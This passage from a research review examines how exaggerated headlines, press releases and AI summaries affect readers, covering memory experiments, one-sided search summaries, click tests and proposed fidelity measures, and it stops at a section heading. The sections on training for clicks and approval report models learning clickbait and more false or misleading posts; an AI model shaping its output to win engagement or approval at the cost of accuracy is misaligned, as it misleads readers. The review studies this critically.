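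The scores don't show how many people believed the exaggeration, because Carcioppolo and colleagues marked the answer "I do not know" as wrong. Someone who has read only "Does air pollution negate the health benefits of a long walk?" should answer "I do not know", since the headline gives no result. The accurate headlines also contained facts that the others lacked, which probably made some questions easier. One memory item stated that street pollution cancels out the value of exercise for most people. The share of participants who marked this as true would measure harm better than the total score.

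The exaggerated headlines did not make people feel more at risk in either experiment, but the measure was not very sensitive. In the first experiment, for example, one statement was that the participant's heavy white wine consumption put them at risk of skin cancer. People who rarely drink wine would disagree with that whatever headline they read.

### Why the headline experiments disagree

One explanation is that the effect on people who read the whole article is small. In the second experiment, the exaggerated headline lowered these readers' memory scores by 0.19 points, on a measure with a standard deviation of about 1. An experiment comparing two separate groups would need more than 400 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. The James Madison experiment had 138 people in total, so it could easily have missed an effect of this size. Ecker and colleagues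 found a much bigger difference with 51 students, but small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size.

The articles also differed. The burglary stories contained two opposite trends, and the headline featured one of them, so readers could easily confuse the two when answering questions about them. A headline about wildfires may have had little to do with most of the questions in the James Madison quiz.

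The students there may also have read more carefully than people scrolling through a news feed. Even if careful reading protects people from a bad headline, it would not help someone who reads only the headline or an AI summary.

### False details in AI summaries

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested whether a wrong detail in an AI summary can change what people remember of something they saw. They adapted a 1978 experiment described in SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). In that experiment, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues showed people slides of a car accident, then gave some of them false information about a road sign, such as a yield sign in place of a stop sign. Those people did worse on later tests of what they had seen.

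In the 2026 version, participants watched a 25-second animation of a red car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian. Half of the animations had a stop sign and half had a yield sign. One or two days later, participants read a summary that named either the right or the wrong sign. They then answered 12 two-choice questions about the animation.

Khusainov (2026) gives the fullest account of the numbers, in *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (Russian for "Faulty AI summaries can distort memories of events"). The analysis included 328 people. Of those who read the accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read the misleading one. On average, participants answered 91.4% of the other 11 questions correctly, so they had not simply forgotten the video.

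The wrong summary clearly changed people's answers, but the experiment can't show how much of the change was in their memories, because someone who never noticed the sign would sensibly trust the summary. The 39-point gap also combines the harm of a wrong summary with the help of a right one, because every summary named a sign. A third group, given a summary that left the sign out, would have shown how well people remember it unaided.

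The 44.8% figure is below 50%, which is why SmarterArticles calls it "worse than a coin toss", but participants may have done no worse than guessing. If about half of them read the misleading summary, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 37% to 52%.

Telling people that AI had written the summary did not help much, if at all. Among people who read the wrong summary, 46.3% of those who thought AI had written it chose the right sign, compared with 43.4% of those who thought a professional transcriber had. With groups of about 80, the true difference could be 10 points in either direction. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) therefore overstates the evidence when it says that knowing an AI wrote the text "offered zero cognitive defense".

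Sim and colleagues introduced the wrong sign themselves by editing ChatGPT summaries to name either the right sign or the wrong one. This let them change one detail at a time, but it also means the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary AI errors distort people's memories.

The researchers also collected real summaries to see what errors AI systems make. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each described the two animations five times, with instructions to be factual and neutral and to write at least 300 words. All 20 summaries contained mistakes, and 12 added things that were not in the video, such as extra pedestrians. Nineteen did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. These rates come from 20 descriptions of two nearly identical animations, so they don't apply to AI video summaries in general. The most common fault, leaving out an event, also differed from the one tested in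 the memory experiment, which was a wrong detail.

*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to reduce that impact. In the experiment, 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-written police report that was either accurate or contained false information. The false information impaired participants' memory and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

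Both safeguards were largely effective. One had people actively look for errors in the report, and the other showed them footage from an officer's body camera. Looking for errors is a more specific task than reading a text labeled as AI-written, which may be why it helped when the label in Sim and colleagues' experiment did not. Watching the footage is like opening the source text of a summary.

### Summaries that tell one side

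An AI summary can also influence people without adding anything to its sources. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, made imitation Google result pages about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. For each topic they wrote four search results about benefits, four about harms and four that were neutral. GPT-4o then summarised these results in about 100 words, with instructions to cover only the benefits or only the harms.

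Of the 2,004 American adults in the experiment, 1,608 saw a page with one of these summaries, and 396 saw only the search results. Everyone then rated the topic on six-point scales. The table shows how far each summary moved the average rating towards its own side, compared with the group that saw no summary.

| | Benefits summary | Harms summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 | 0.40 |
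| Willingness to use it | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Views on related policy | 0.06 | 0.34 |

Chance could easily explain the two smallest shifts. The effects were consistent across all three outcomes only for the summaries about harms, although the paper describes them as consistent overall. Benefits summaries had more influence on people who knew less about the topic, and both kinds tended to have more influence on people who trusted AI. Moving a harms summary from the middle of the page to the top shifted attitudes by another 0.26 points, but moving a benefits summary made no clear difference.

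These summaries used only information from the search results, so claim checking would probably give them a support rate close to 100%. Their fault was in which information they included and left out. They were deliberately one-sided, so the experiment shows how such a summary can affect readers, but not how often search engines produce one. Participants could not click on any of the results, and most finished the study in about five minutes.

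Someone whose attitude changes, such as a reader who becomes warier of raw milk after reading about its risks, may have a more accurate view as a result. To identify harm, the researchers would also have had to ask people what they thought the search results contained, or compare people's beliefs with the evidence.

AI summaries can also change what people intend to buy. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* covers an experiment by Alessa and colleagues in which 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. For positive reviews, people said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after reading the summary and 52.3% of the time after reading the original. In separate tests, the summaries changed the sentiment of the reviews in 26.5% of cases.

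In an example from ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, an AI summary describes a headlamp as bright, versatile and perfect for camping, but leaves out that the reviewer complained about a stiff headband and an awkward charging port and took off two stars.

This is a form of exaggeration, because dropping the complaints makes the overall verdict stronger. But the experiment compared AI summaries with full reviews, so it can't separate the effect of the missing complaints from that of a shorter, clearer text. A second summary of the same length that kept the complaints would have separated the two. Participants also didn't spend any money, and 70 people is a small sample.

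Asking people whether a summary influenced them would be a poor substitute for these tests. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants preferred user reviews to AI summaries and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants said it was. Some were influenced by summaries they had marked as unhelpful.

### When AI summaries improve recall

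Accurate AI summaries can help people learn. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) compared summaries by GPT-4o with texts by people. In their first experiment, 193 participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 in either a GPT-4o summary or a post adapted from a University of Washington history site. Those who read the GPT-4o summary answered more factual questions correctly.

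The difference was 0.48 standard deviations, so the average reader of the AI summary did better than about 68% of those who read the post. But Karell and colleagues had given GPT-4o the quiz questions and answers and told it to include the necessary information. They did this so that both texts would contain the same facts, and they acknowledge that it may be a best case for AI.

Their second experiment was fairer and much larger, with about 1,900 people. It compared AI summaries with Wikipedia articles edited to a similar length, and added a second event, the 1968 student protests of the Third World Liberation Front. This time GPT-4o wrote its summaries without seeing the questions, and Karell and colleagues chose questions that readers of any of the texts could answer. Readers of the AI summaries again scored 0.48 standard deviations higher. Labelling the summaries as AI-written made no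 significant difference. The AI summaries had shorter sentences and were easier to read, which may be why people remembered more from them.

This doesn't contradict the experiments on false details. Karell and colleagues tested whether people remember correct facts from an AI summary, while Sim and colleagues tested what happens when one of the facts is wrong. If clear writing makes correct facts easier to remember, it may also make incorrect ones easier to remember, but neither experiment tested that.

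Karell and colleagues also had GPT-4o write politically conservative and liberal versions of each summary. People who read these still scored higher than people who read Wikipedia. Readers of a slanted summary can therefore do well on a factual quiz, but a quiz about dates and numbers would miss the kind of attitude change that one-sided summaries caused in the search experiment.

### The missing experiment

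Most of the experiments with AI summaries tested false details or one-sided selection. The best evidence about exaggerated research findings comes from studies of texts written by people. Carcioppolo and colleagues tested exaggerated headlines, and Boutron and colleagues tested how clinicians responded to abstracts with spin. The product study tested a kind of exaggeration in AI summaries, but they were summaries of reviews, and the outcome was willingness to buy.

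An older experiment suggests that stronger wording alone can affect memory. According to SmarterArticles, Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents in 1974 and asked how fast the cars were going. People gave higher speeds when the question used "smashed" than when it used "hit" or another milder verb. A week later, those who had heard "smashed" were also more likely to report broken glass, although the films showed none. The experiment tested verbs in questions about films, so its results may not apply to causal claims in summaries of medical trials.

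None of these experiments tested what people thought a study had found after reading either a faithful or an exaggerated AI summary of it. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes an experiment with a similar design. Participants read an article, then either read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. In each case the AI either kept to the facts or mixed in misinformation. Participants then said whether each of 15 points, ten real and five false, had appeared in the article. They could answer "Unsure", and they rated their confidence. Researchers could use the same procedure with exaggerated claims in place of the false ones.

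The invented study of napping night-shift nurses shows how this could work. Two groups would read different summaries of it:

- **Faithful:** "Night-shift nurses who napped for 20 minutes before driving home had 30% fewer near-misses, but only those who had slept less than five hours benefited."
- **Exaggerated:** "Night-shift nurses who napped for 20 minutes before driving home had 30% fewer near-misses."

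A third group would read the full article, and a fourth would read nothing. Many people already believe that naps make tired drivers safer, so without the fourth group the researchers could not tell whether the exaggerated summary had misled people or had only failed to correct them.

Everyone would then answer a memory question and an inference question. The memory question could ask which nurses benefited and offer the answers "all of them", "those who had slept less than five hours", "none of them" and "I don't know". The inference question could describe a nurse who slept eight hours before a shift and ask whether the study gives her a reason to nap before driving home. People who had read nothing would answer both by guessing what such a study would find.

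For each question, the researchers would count only the people who gave the answer that was too broad:

harm = share giving the too-broad answer after the exaggerated summary − share giving it after the faithful one

If 60% of the first group and 25% of the second thought all the nurses benefited, the harm would be 35 percentage points. Counting "I don't know" separately would distinguish false beliefs from uncertainty, either of which could lower scores in the headline experiments. The researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller difference, such as 40% against 30%.

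A better experiment would use 20 or more studies, since the result from a single study about naps might depend on the topic. Each participant would read summaries of a few studies, some faithful and some exaggerated. The researchers should start with exaggerated summaries that AI systems actually wrote, then correct only the exaggerated words to make the faithful versions. This would keep the length and style almost the same, and it would test real AI errors, which Sim and colleagues' edited summaries did not. Repeating the questions a few days later would show whether readers who saw the qualifier still remember it.

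The same experiment could test the scales for claim strength and scope. One group could read that napping "is associated with" fewer near-misses, a second that it "might reduce" them, and a third that it "reduces" them. If the first two groups gave the same answers about cause and effect, the difference between those levels would matter little to readers, even if it matters to scientists. Another version could change "had" to "have" to test whether the change of tense that accounts for most of Peters and Chin-Yee's score misleads readers.

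## What rewards exaggeration and what reduces it

For health news, the evidence mostly goes against the assumption, often made by press officers and scientists, that bold claims attract journalists and caveats put them off. Where the assumption holds, anyone who writes about research has a reason to exaggerate, and a company that judges its AI summaries by clicks or ratings might be rewarding exaggeration too. Google, for instance, defended its AI headlines in Discover by citing user satisfaction.

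### Coverage of bold and cautious press releases

In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) applied the scales from their 2014 study of universities to 534 press releases from journals such as The Lancet, Science and Nature. They also checked which releases led to any news stories.

| Feature of the release | Covered if it had the feature | Covered if it did not | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
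|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated advice | 34% of 56 | 53% of 191 | −19 (−34 to −5) |
| Exaggerated causal claim | 66% of 35 | 49% of 129 | +17 (−1 to +35) |
| Caveat about advice | 48% of 29 | 56% of 159 | −8 (−28 to +12) |
| Caveat about a causal claim | 63% of 62 | 47% of 366 | +16 (+3 to +29) |

The rows on exaggeration cover only the journals' releases. For caveats, which are rarer, the researchers added the university releases, making 996 releases and 1,250 news stories in all.

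Sumner and colleagues report finding no evidence that exaggeration increases coverage. For causal claims, this finding is weaker than it sounds, because the interval for the difference in coverage runs from almost zero to a gain of 35 points. The evidence for caveats is stronger, since releases with a causal caveat received more coverage, but those releases may have differed in other ways, such as reporting larger studies.

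When a press release had a caveat about a causal claim, 46% of the news stories had one too, compared with 10% when the release had none. But only about one release in seven had such a caveat, and journalists might ignore caveats more often if they became routine.

### A randomised trial of 312 press releases

*Randomising* the wording of releases deals with the problem that cautious releases may differ in other ways. In *Claims of causality in health news*, nine UK press offices sent researchers their draft releases, and the researchers assigned each one at random to a group:

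- **Matched claims (64 releases):** the researchers suggested cautious wording, such as "may", for observational studies and direct causal wording for experiments.
- **Causality statement (79):** they suggested a sentence on what the study design could show, such as a warning that an observational study can't establish that wine caused the extra cancers.
- **Both (80):** they made both kinds of suggestion.
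- **Control (89):** they suggested an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

The press offices could reject any suggestion. Two researchers who didn't know the groups then coded the 2,257 news stories that followed.

The trial has two sets of results. An *intention-to-treat* analysis compares the groups as the researchers assigned them, even if a press office ignored the suggestion. An *as-treated* analysis compares releases by what they contained when they went out.

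| News stories with | Intention to treat | As treated |
|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% against 52% | 60% against 32% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 62% against 60% | 67% against 39% |
| A statement about causality | 15% against 10% | 20% against under 1% |

The as-treated differences are much larger, but those comparisons are not randomised. A press officer who writes carefully may work with scientists who also speak carefully to journalists. The only statistically significant intention-to-treat difference was for headlines, in the group that received both suggestions. In the group with matched claims alone, 49% of headlines matched the evidence, slightly fewer than in the control group.

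The intention-to-treat differences are small partly because the suggestions changed few releases. Of the 144 releases in the two groups due to receive matched claims, 55 already had them and 30 made no causal claim. The researchers suggested new main claims for the other 59, and press offices accepted 35. Among releases about observational studies, 91% in these groups ended up with cautious main claims, compared with 82% in the others.

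If a matched release raises the chance of a matched claim in the news by 28 points, as the as-treated results suggest, a 9-point gap between the groups' releases would produce a gap of only about 2.5 points in the news (0.09 × 28). The trial found a gap of 2 points. For causality statements, the same calculation predicts about 4.5 points, and the trial found 5. The results are therefore compatible with an effect of the size that the as-treated analysis suggests, but also with no effect.

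Coverage was 55% both with and without the suggestions to match claims. This is only mildly reassuring, because the releases in the two sets were so similar. Causality statements are a better test, because 40% of releases had one when the researchers suggested it, compared with 17% when they didn't. Coverage was 53% with that suggestion and 56% without it, a difference that chance could explain. In the as-treated analysis, coverage was 66% for releases with a causality statement and 52% for those without. Caution seems unlikely to cause a large loss of coverage, but the trial can't rule out a small one.

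### Why overstatement fell in 2015

Press offices had become more cautious before the researchers suggested anything. Knowing about the trial may have changed how they wrote, or the offices that volunteered may already have been improving.

In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) looked for a wider change by comparing releases from the first half of 2014 with releases from the first half of 2015, just after the BMJ published the original study. The releases came from the BMJ and the 20 universities in that study. They counted a release as overstated if it said one thing causes or "can cause" another when the evidence was observational and the paper had made no such claim.

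The rate fell from 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 45%) to 13% (6% to 25%). The publicity around the study may have helped, but the fall could also be *regression to the mean*, where an unusually high result tends to be followed by one nearer the average even when nothing has changed. The rate in 2011 was 19%, measured slightly differently, so 2014 may have been a bad year. The comparison also included only 98 releases. Later data would help, because a rate that stayed near 13% would be hard to explain by chance.

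Overstatement in news stories fell from 30% to 20%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues point out that even a real improvement in press releases would have a smaller effect on the news. If 70% of stories overstate when the release does and 15% overstate when it doesn't, the change in releases should reduce overstatement in the news only from about 30% to 22%.

They also estimate that 40% of the observational papers in their sample already made causal claims, which better press releases would not have fixed. They left those papers out of the comparison.

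### Headlines that win click tests

Press releases and online headlines both compete for attention, but journalists can read a whole release before deciding whether to use it, while online readers decide whether to click after seeing little more than the headline. Upworthy, an American site that helped make clickbait popular, chose its headlines by showing different versions to visitors at random and counting clicks. Researchers now have the results of 32,487 of these tests, run from January 2013 to April 2015.

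One of Upworthy's early successes was a video originally captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family". It drew 17 million views after the site changed the caption to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", according to *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025).

Negative words in a headline slightly increase clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of Upworthy's headline tests and found that each negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so one negative word would add roughly three clicks per 10,000 views. Upworthy randomised whole headlines rather than single words, so other differences between the headlines may explain part of the effect.

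Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, compared 24,333 pairs of headlines and found that the winners were also longer and more often contained "I", "she" or "a". They treat "a" and "an" as signs of generality, which is different from overgeneralisation. For example, "a trial of 40 men" contains "a" but is narrower than "men". All the features together picked the winner 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the study found no simple way to write a winning headline.

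Vaguer headlines attract more clicks only up to a point. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias scored headlines in 8,977 tests for *concreteness*, using people's ratings of individual words. "Tomato" gets 5 and "idea" gets 1.62, while names of people, places and organisations automatically get 5. In tests with the vaguest headlines, their model predicts a click rate of 0.91% for a more concrete headline and 0.86% for a less concrete one. In tests with the most concrete headlines, it predicts 1.06% for the more concrete headline and 1.17% for the less concrete one. More concrete wording reduced clicks in a range covering about half of the tests and increased them in a range covering only 9%.

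An editor who follows these results will therefore often remove detail, possibly including qualifiers that readers need. But concreteness, like the informativeness score for clickbait, doesn't measure accuracy.

Advice about other wording is less consistent. According to The Journalist's Resource, simple headlines won more clicks in tests at Upworthy and The Washington Post, but Gligorić and colleagues found no clear effect of a standard readability score. *The Language That Drives Engagement* (Banerjee and Urminsky, 2025) found that earlier research and industry advice often identified cues that affected engagement, but were sometimes wrong about whether those cues raised or lowered it.

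These analyses compare headlines' wording with their clicks but don't check the headlines against the articles, so they don't show whether exaggerated headlines get more clicks. Researchers could test this by grading whether each headline in a pair makes a stronger claim than the article, and by how much. The question still matters because newsrooms now also run click tests on AI-assisted headlines, as Chartbeat's *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement* describes.

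### Training models to win clicks

Companies can also use click results to train the model that writes the headlines. In an early example, *Let AI Entertain You* (2023) describes using a second model to predict how much engagement a text will attract, to improve subject lines for a social network. It warns that text that seems more informative or better written won't necessarily get more clicks.

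A common method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). The model receives pairs of texts, and training makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(winner) ÷ π₀(winner)) − log(π(loser) ÷ π₀(loser))])

Here π is the probability the model gives to a headline for the article, and π₀ is its value before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. Training reduces the loss by widening the gap between the winning and losing headlines. Accuracy isn't in the formula, so it affects training only if accurate headlines tend to win.

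Sudhir (2026) reports in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* that when researchers at Yale trained a model in this way on Upworthy's tests, it used clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as often and its vocabulary shrank. ScienceBlog's *AI That Asks “Why” Writes Better Headlines* credits the work to Tong Wang, K. Sudhir and Hengguang Zhou, and lists "shocking" and "unbelievable" among the words such models overuse.

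Many headline tests have no clear winner. In an example from Sudhir, a headline about the $3 million cost of an execution got 19 clicks from 3,017 views. Another for the same article, about the execution of innocent people, got 26 clicks from 2,974 views. Its click rate was 39% higher, but chance could easily produce a gap of seven clicks. Across thousands of such pairs, a model may learn to favor the few words that appear slightly more often in winning headlines than in losing ones.

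As a remedy, the Yale researchers had a language model suggest why one headline beat another, checked those explanations against more tests, and used the ones those tests supported to guide training. People preferred the resulting headlines to those from ordinary DPO, and the method worked well with only a quarter of the tests. It may well reduce clickbait, but a headline can exaggerate without using any clickbait phrases, as "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" did.

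*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) has the same gap. It uses two smaller models to steer a language model as it writes. One rewards engaging wording and the other penalises clickbait, and an editor can adjust the balance. The clickbait model was trained on neutral headlines and livelier versions that a language model wrote, so it mainly targets style. A third smaller model could compare each headline with its article and penalise exaggeration.

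### Training models to win approval

The closest experiment to training a summariser on approval is by El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For the posts, a model read a news article and wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different personalities, each of whom chose a version. The training used the version that most of them preferred:

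loss = −average of log π(winning post | article)

This makes the model more likely to produce the winning posts when given those articles. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for false claims and other problems.

| Messages with false or misleading claims | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and reasons |
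|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media posts | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media posts | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales pitches | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |

The study's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's rate fell by more than a quarter over the same training but still ended higher than Qwen's. Both models won more approval, with Qwen's new posts beating its old ones in 57.5% of contests and Llama's in 52.4%. Accuracy can therefore either fall or improve when approval rises.

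El and Zou also tested one result on people. Participants chose the trained Llama's product descriptions over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Llama's rate of misleading pitches had risen by only about three per 1,000, so most of that preference must have had another cause. The findings on posts and elections come only from simulated audiences.

Those audiences saw the competing messages but not the source text. In one post, a trained model changed "at least 78" deaths in a bombing in Pakistan to 80. Even a voter who cares a great deal about accuracy can't penalise that change if they see only the posts. The models were instructed to stay truthful, but they still made such errors. Similarly, the request for accuracy backfired with some models in 2025.

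Majority voting can also magnify a slight preference. If each of 20 independent voters has a 55% chance of preferring an exaggerated post to a faithful one, the exaggerated post wins about 67% of contests, with ties split evenly. The training data then contains about twice as many exaggerated winners as faithful ones.

### Whether ordinary preference training does the same

Developers usually train chatbots partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. Peters and Chin-Yee suggested that this may reward confident, broad statements and so explain some of the overgeneralisation they found. Their explanation requires that raters prefer such statements, that training on those preferences makes the model produce more of them, and that the effect carries over to summaries.

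The evidence on what raters prefer is mixed. In the 2026 survey on generics, people found hedged conclusions slightly less credible, but most chose "this study suggests" as the best way to report a treatment result. A rater comparing two long answers in a hurry might choose differently.

The effect of training has better support. The Yale and *Moloch's Bargain* experiments show that models can learn bad habits when they are trained on the outputs that win. However, neither experiment used ordinary preference data, and one model in *Moloch's Bargain* wrote fewer false posts after training.

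The hypothesis that ordinary preference training makes summaries exaggerate is still conjecture. A simple version of it doesn't predict the behaviour of models such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, which tended to weaken or over-qualify scientific claims. But these models also went through other kinds of training, so their behaviour doesn't disprove the hypothesis.

Developers could test whether raters reward exaggeration by taking pairs of summaries that people have already compared and grading both against the source text. If the more exaggerated summary won 60% of the time, raters would be rewarding exaggeration or something that goes with it, such as brevity. Developers could then train one copy of a model on all the pairs and another only on pairs where the winner was at least as faithful as the loser. Comparing the two copies would show how much raters' choosing the less faithful summary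 affects new summaries.

### Trust in research summaries

Trust ratings seem more likely than clicks to reflect accuracy. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people, most of whom had doctorates, to judge abstracts of machine-learning papers. Each paper had three abstracts: the researchers' original, the same abstract edited by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, and one the model wrote from the full paper. Some participants knew how each abstract was written. The others had to guess and were right in 35 of 98 cases, about what chance would produce.

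The table shows average trust on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Abstract | Participants who knew | Participants who guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Edited by AI | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Written by AI | 0.54 | 0.51 |

People who knew about the AI editing trusted the edited abstracts 0.55 points more than people who had to guess, although knowing about it could not make the abstracts more accurate. The two groups contained different people, so chance may account for some of the gap. When choosing a favourite abstract, 55% of the people who knew picked the AI-edited version, while those who had to guess showed no clear preference.

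Participants saw the title and abstract but not the paper, so they had to rely on other signs of quality. One distrusted an abstract because it contained no numbers, a test that an abstract with a wrong number would have passed.

Akpinar and colleagues measured what people thought of the abstracts but didn't measure whether the abstracts matched the papers, so the experiment can't show how closely trust follows accuracy. It does show why a high rating is poor evidence of fidelity. The raters had no source text to check, and neither did the people who clicked on Upworthy's headlines or the simulated voters who compared posts.

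Ratings might better reflect how faithful a summary is to its source if people read the source first. A researcher could test this by grading the three abstracts of each paper for exaggeration, then having one group rate them without seeing the paper and another rate them after reading it. If only the second group gave exaggerated abstracts lower ratings, the problem would be that raters lacked information. If neither group did, ratings would be a poor substitute for checking the claims, even when raters had read the paper.

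## A combined test for AI-written summaries

No single measure catches every way a summary can exaggerate. A support rate ignores missing qualifiers, for example, and the causal scale doesn't record whom a finding applies to. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) describes overclaiming as overstating the scope, exclusivity or certainty of a scientific claim, but measures only certainty, on the grounds that there is no known dedicated metric for the whole problem.

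Researchers could combine the existing measures into one test. The procedure described here is a proposal, not an established standard.

### Papers, writers and coders

The researcher first chooses the papers and decides which text counts as the source. The source should be the text the AI system received, preferably the full paper, because Thelwall found that a model often read the same result as stronger in the abstract than in the discussion.

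The age of the papers also matters. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedges such as "may" and "suggest" have become 22.8% rarer in machine-learning abstracts since language models came into wide use, while assertive words such as "prove" are about as common as before. Recent papers therefore have fewer hedges for a summary to drop, which may make a system look more faithful. For a fair comparison, every system should summarise the same papers.

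Each paper then needs an AI summary and a human one, written for the same readers and to the same length. Lyu and Ke found that the length of model-written summaries varied greatly, so the researcher should set a range, such as 90 to 110 words, and ask for a new summary if one falls outside it.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, show how to collect the human summaries. They had 81 people write 120 summaries from the same prompts as the models, with up to two hours for each summary and no AI tools. Raters scored these summaries 0.32 to 0.45 points higher for faithfulness, on a five-point scale, than summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The lead was slightly smaller for older human summaries, which the models may have seen in training.

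The instructions should also tell all the writers to add nothing from outside the paper. When Liu and colleagues checked news stories about research against the papers alone, the stories written by humans had lower support scores than those written by models (0.69 against 0.74), because journalists add background that is true but not in the paper. The gap disappeared when the checkers could also search the web.

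Coders should see the summaries in random order and not know who wrote them. Liu and colleagues didn't tell their raters that one of the six summaries of each text was by a person. Coders may still recognize a writer by style, so they should also guess who wrote each summary. If they guess much better than chance, hiding the names has not worked.

### Four codes for each summary

| Measure | Question | Possible codes |
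|---|---|---|
| Support | Does the source text state this claim? | Supported, contradicted, absent |
| Claim strength | Is the claim at the same level as in the source? | Raised, same, lowered |
| Scope | Does it cover the same people, conditions and period? | Broadened, same, narrowed |
| Qualifiers | Which of the source's important qualifiers does the summary keep? | Number kept, out of those listed |

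Coders should list the important qualifiers before they read any summary, so that the summaries don't influence what they consider important. When judging scope, they should ignore a change from "was" to "is" unless it changes who or what the finding covers. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six ready-made questions on certainty, such as whether a summary turns a preliminary finding into an established fact.

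People overlook errors when they judge whether a whole summary is faithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, looked at four collections in which people had given each summary a single label. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. But the labels often behaved more like an average over the sentences, so a summary with one unsupported sentence in three could still be labelled faithful.

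In each of the four collections, between 2% and 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful contained a sentence that all five of the researchers' models marked as unfaithful. An annotator rechecked 78 of these sentences and found that 61 were unfaithful. The statistical evidence for averaging is clear in only two of the collections, but the 61 errors justify coding each claim separately.

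The significance test also needs one verdict per paper. To reach it, coders can choose the paper's main finding in advance and record whether the summary broadens, narrows or preserves the finding's scope.

### An invented example with 100 papers

Suppose an AI system summarises 100 papers. It broadens the main finding in 28 summaries, narrows it in three and keeps the scope the same in 69. These numbers are invented but close to the real counts for DeepSeek in Peters and Chin-Yee's study.

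The *gross rate* is the share of summaries that broaden the finding:

gross rate = 28 ÷ 100 = 28%

Its 95% confidence interval is about 20% to 37%. The *net rate*, like the net rise in that study, subtracts the summaries that narrow it:

net rate = (28 − 3) ÷ 100 = 25 percentage points

The gross rate shows how often a reader will meet a finding that is too broad, and the net rate shows whether the system broadens findings more often than it narrows them.

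*McNemar's test* checks whether chance could explain the lean. It uses only the 31 summaries that changed the scope. If the system had no tendency in either direction, each change would be equally likely to broaden or narrow the finding, like a coin toss. In 31 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 3 happens about once in 215,000 tries. The usual formula gives the same verdict without adding up coin tosses:

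χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (28 − 3)² ÷ (28 + 3) = 625 ÷ 31 ≈ 20.2

Here b is the number broadened and c is the number narrowed. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and this one is far larger than chance would normally produce.

The version of the test matters when results are closer. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes 161 cancer patients, of whom 16 gained a complete response after further treatment and six lost one. The formula gives a p-value of 0.033, but the exact version, which works like the coin tosses, gives 0.053. Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact version because it misses too many real differences. They recommend the formula or a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. The mid-p version did not produce false alarms more than 5% of the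 time in any of 9,595 simulated situations.

The test result doesn't depend on the 69 unchanged summaries. If the system had made the same 31 changes in 1,000 papers, χ² would still be 20.2, but the net rate would be only 2.5 points. Researchers should therefore always report the rates with the test result.

A second McNemar's test can compare the AI system with the human writers. Suppose the human writers broadened 12 of the 100 findings, including seven of the 28 that the AI system broadened. That leaves 21 findings that only the AI system broadened and five that only the human writers did. The test statistic is (21 − 5)² ÷ 26, or about 9.8, so the AI system broadened significantly more findings than the human writers did.

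Testing all four measures and reporting the most striking result would raise the chance of at least one false positive from 5% to as much as 19%. Researchers should name their main measure in advance, as clinical researchers do with a trial's primary outcome.

### What an average would hide

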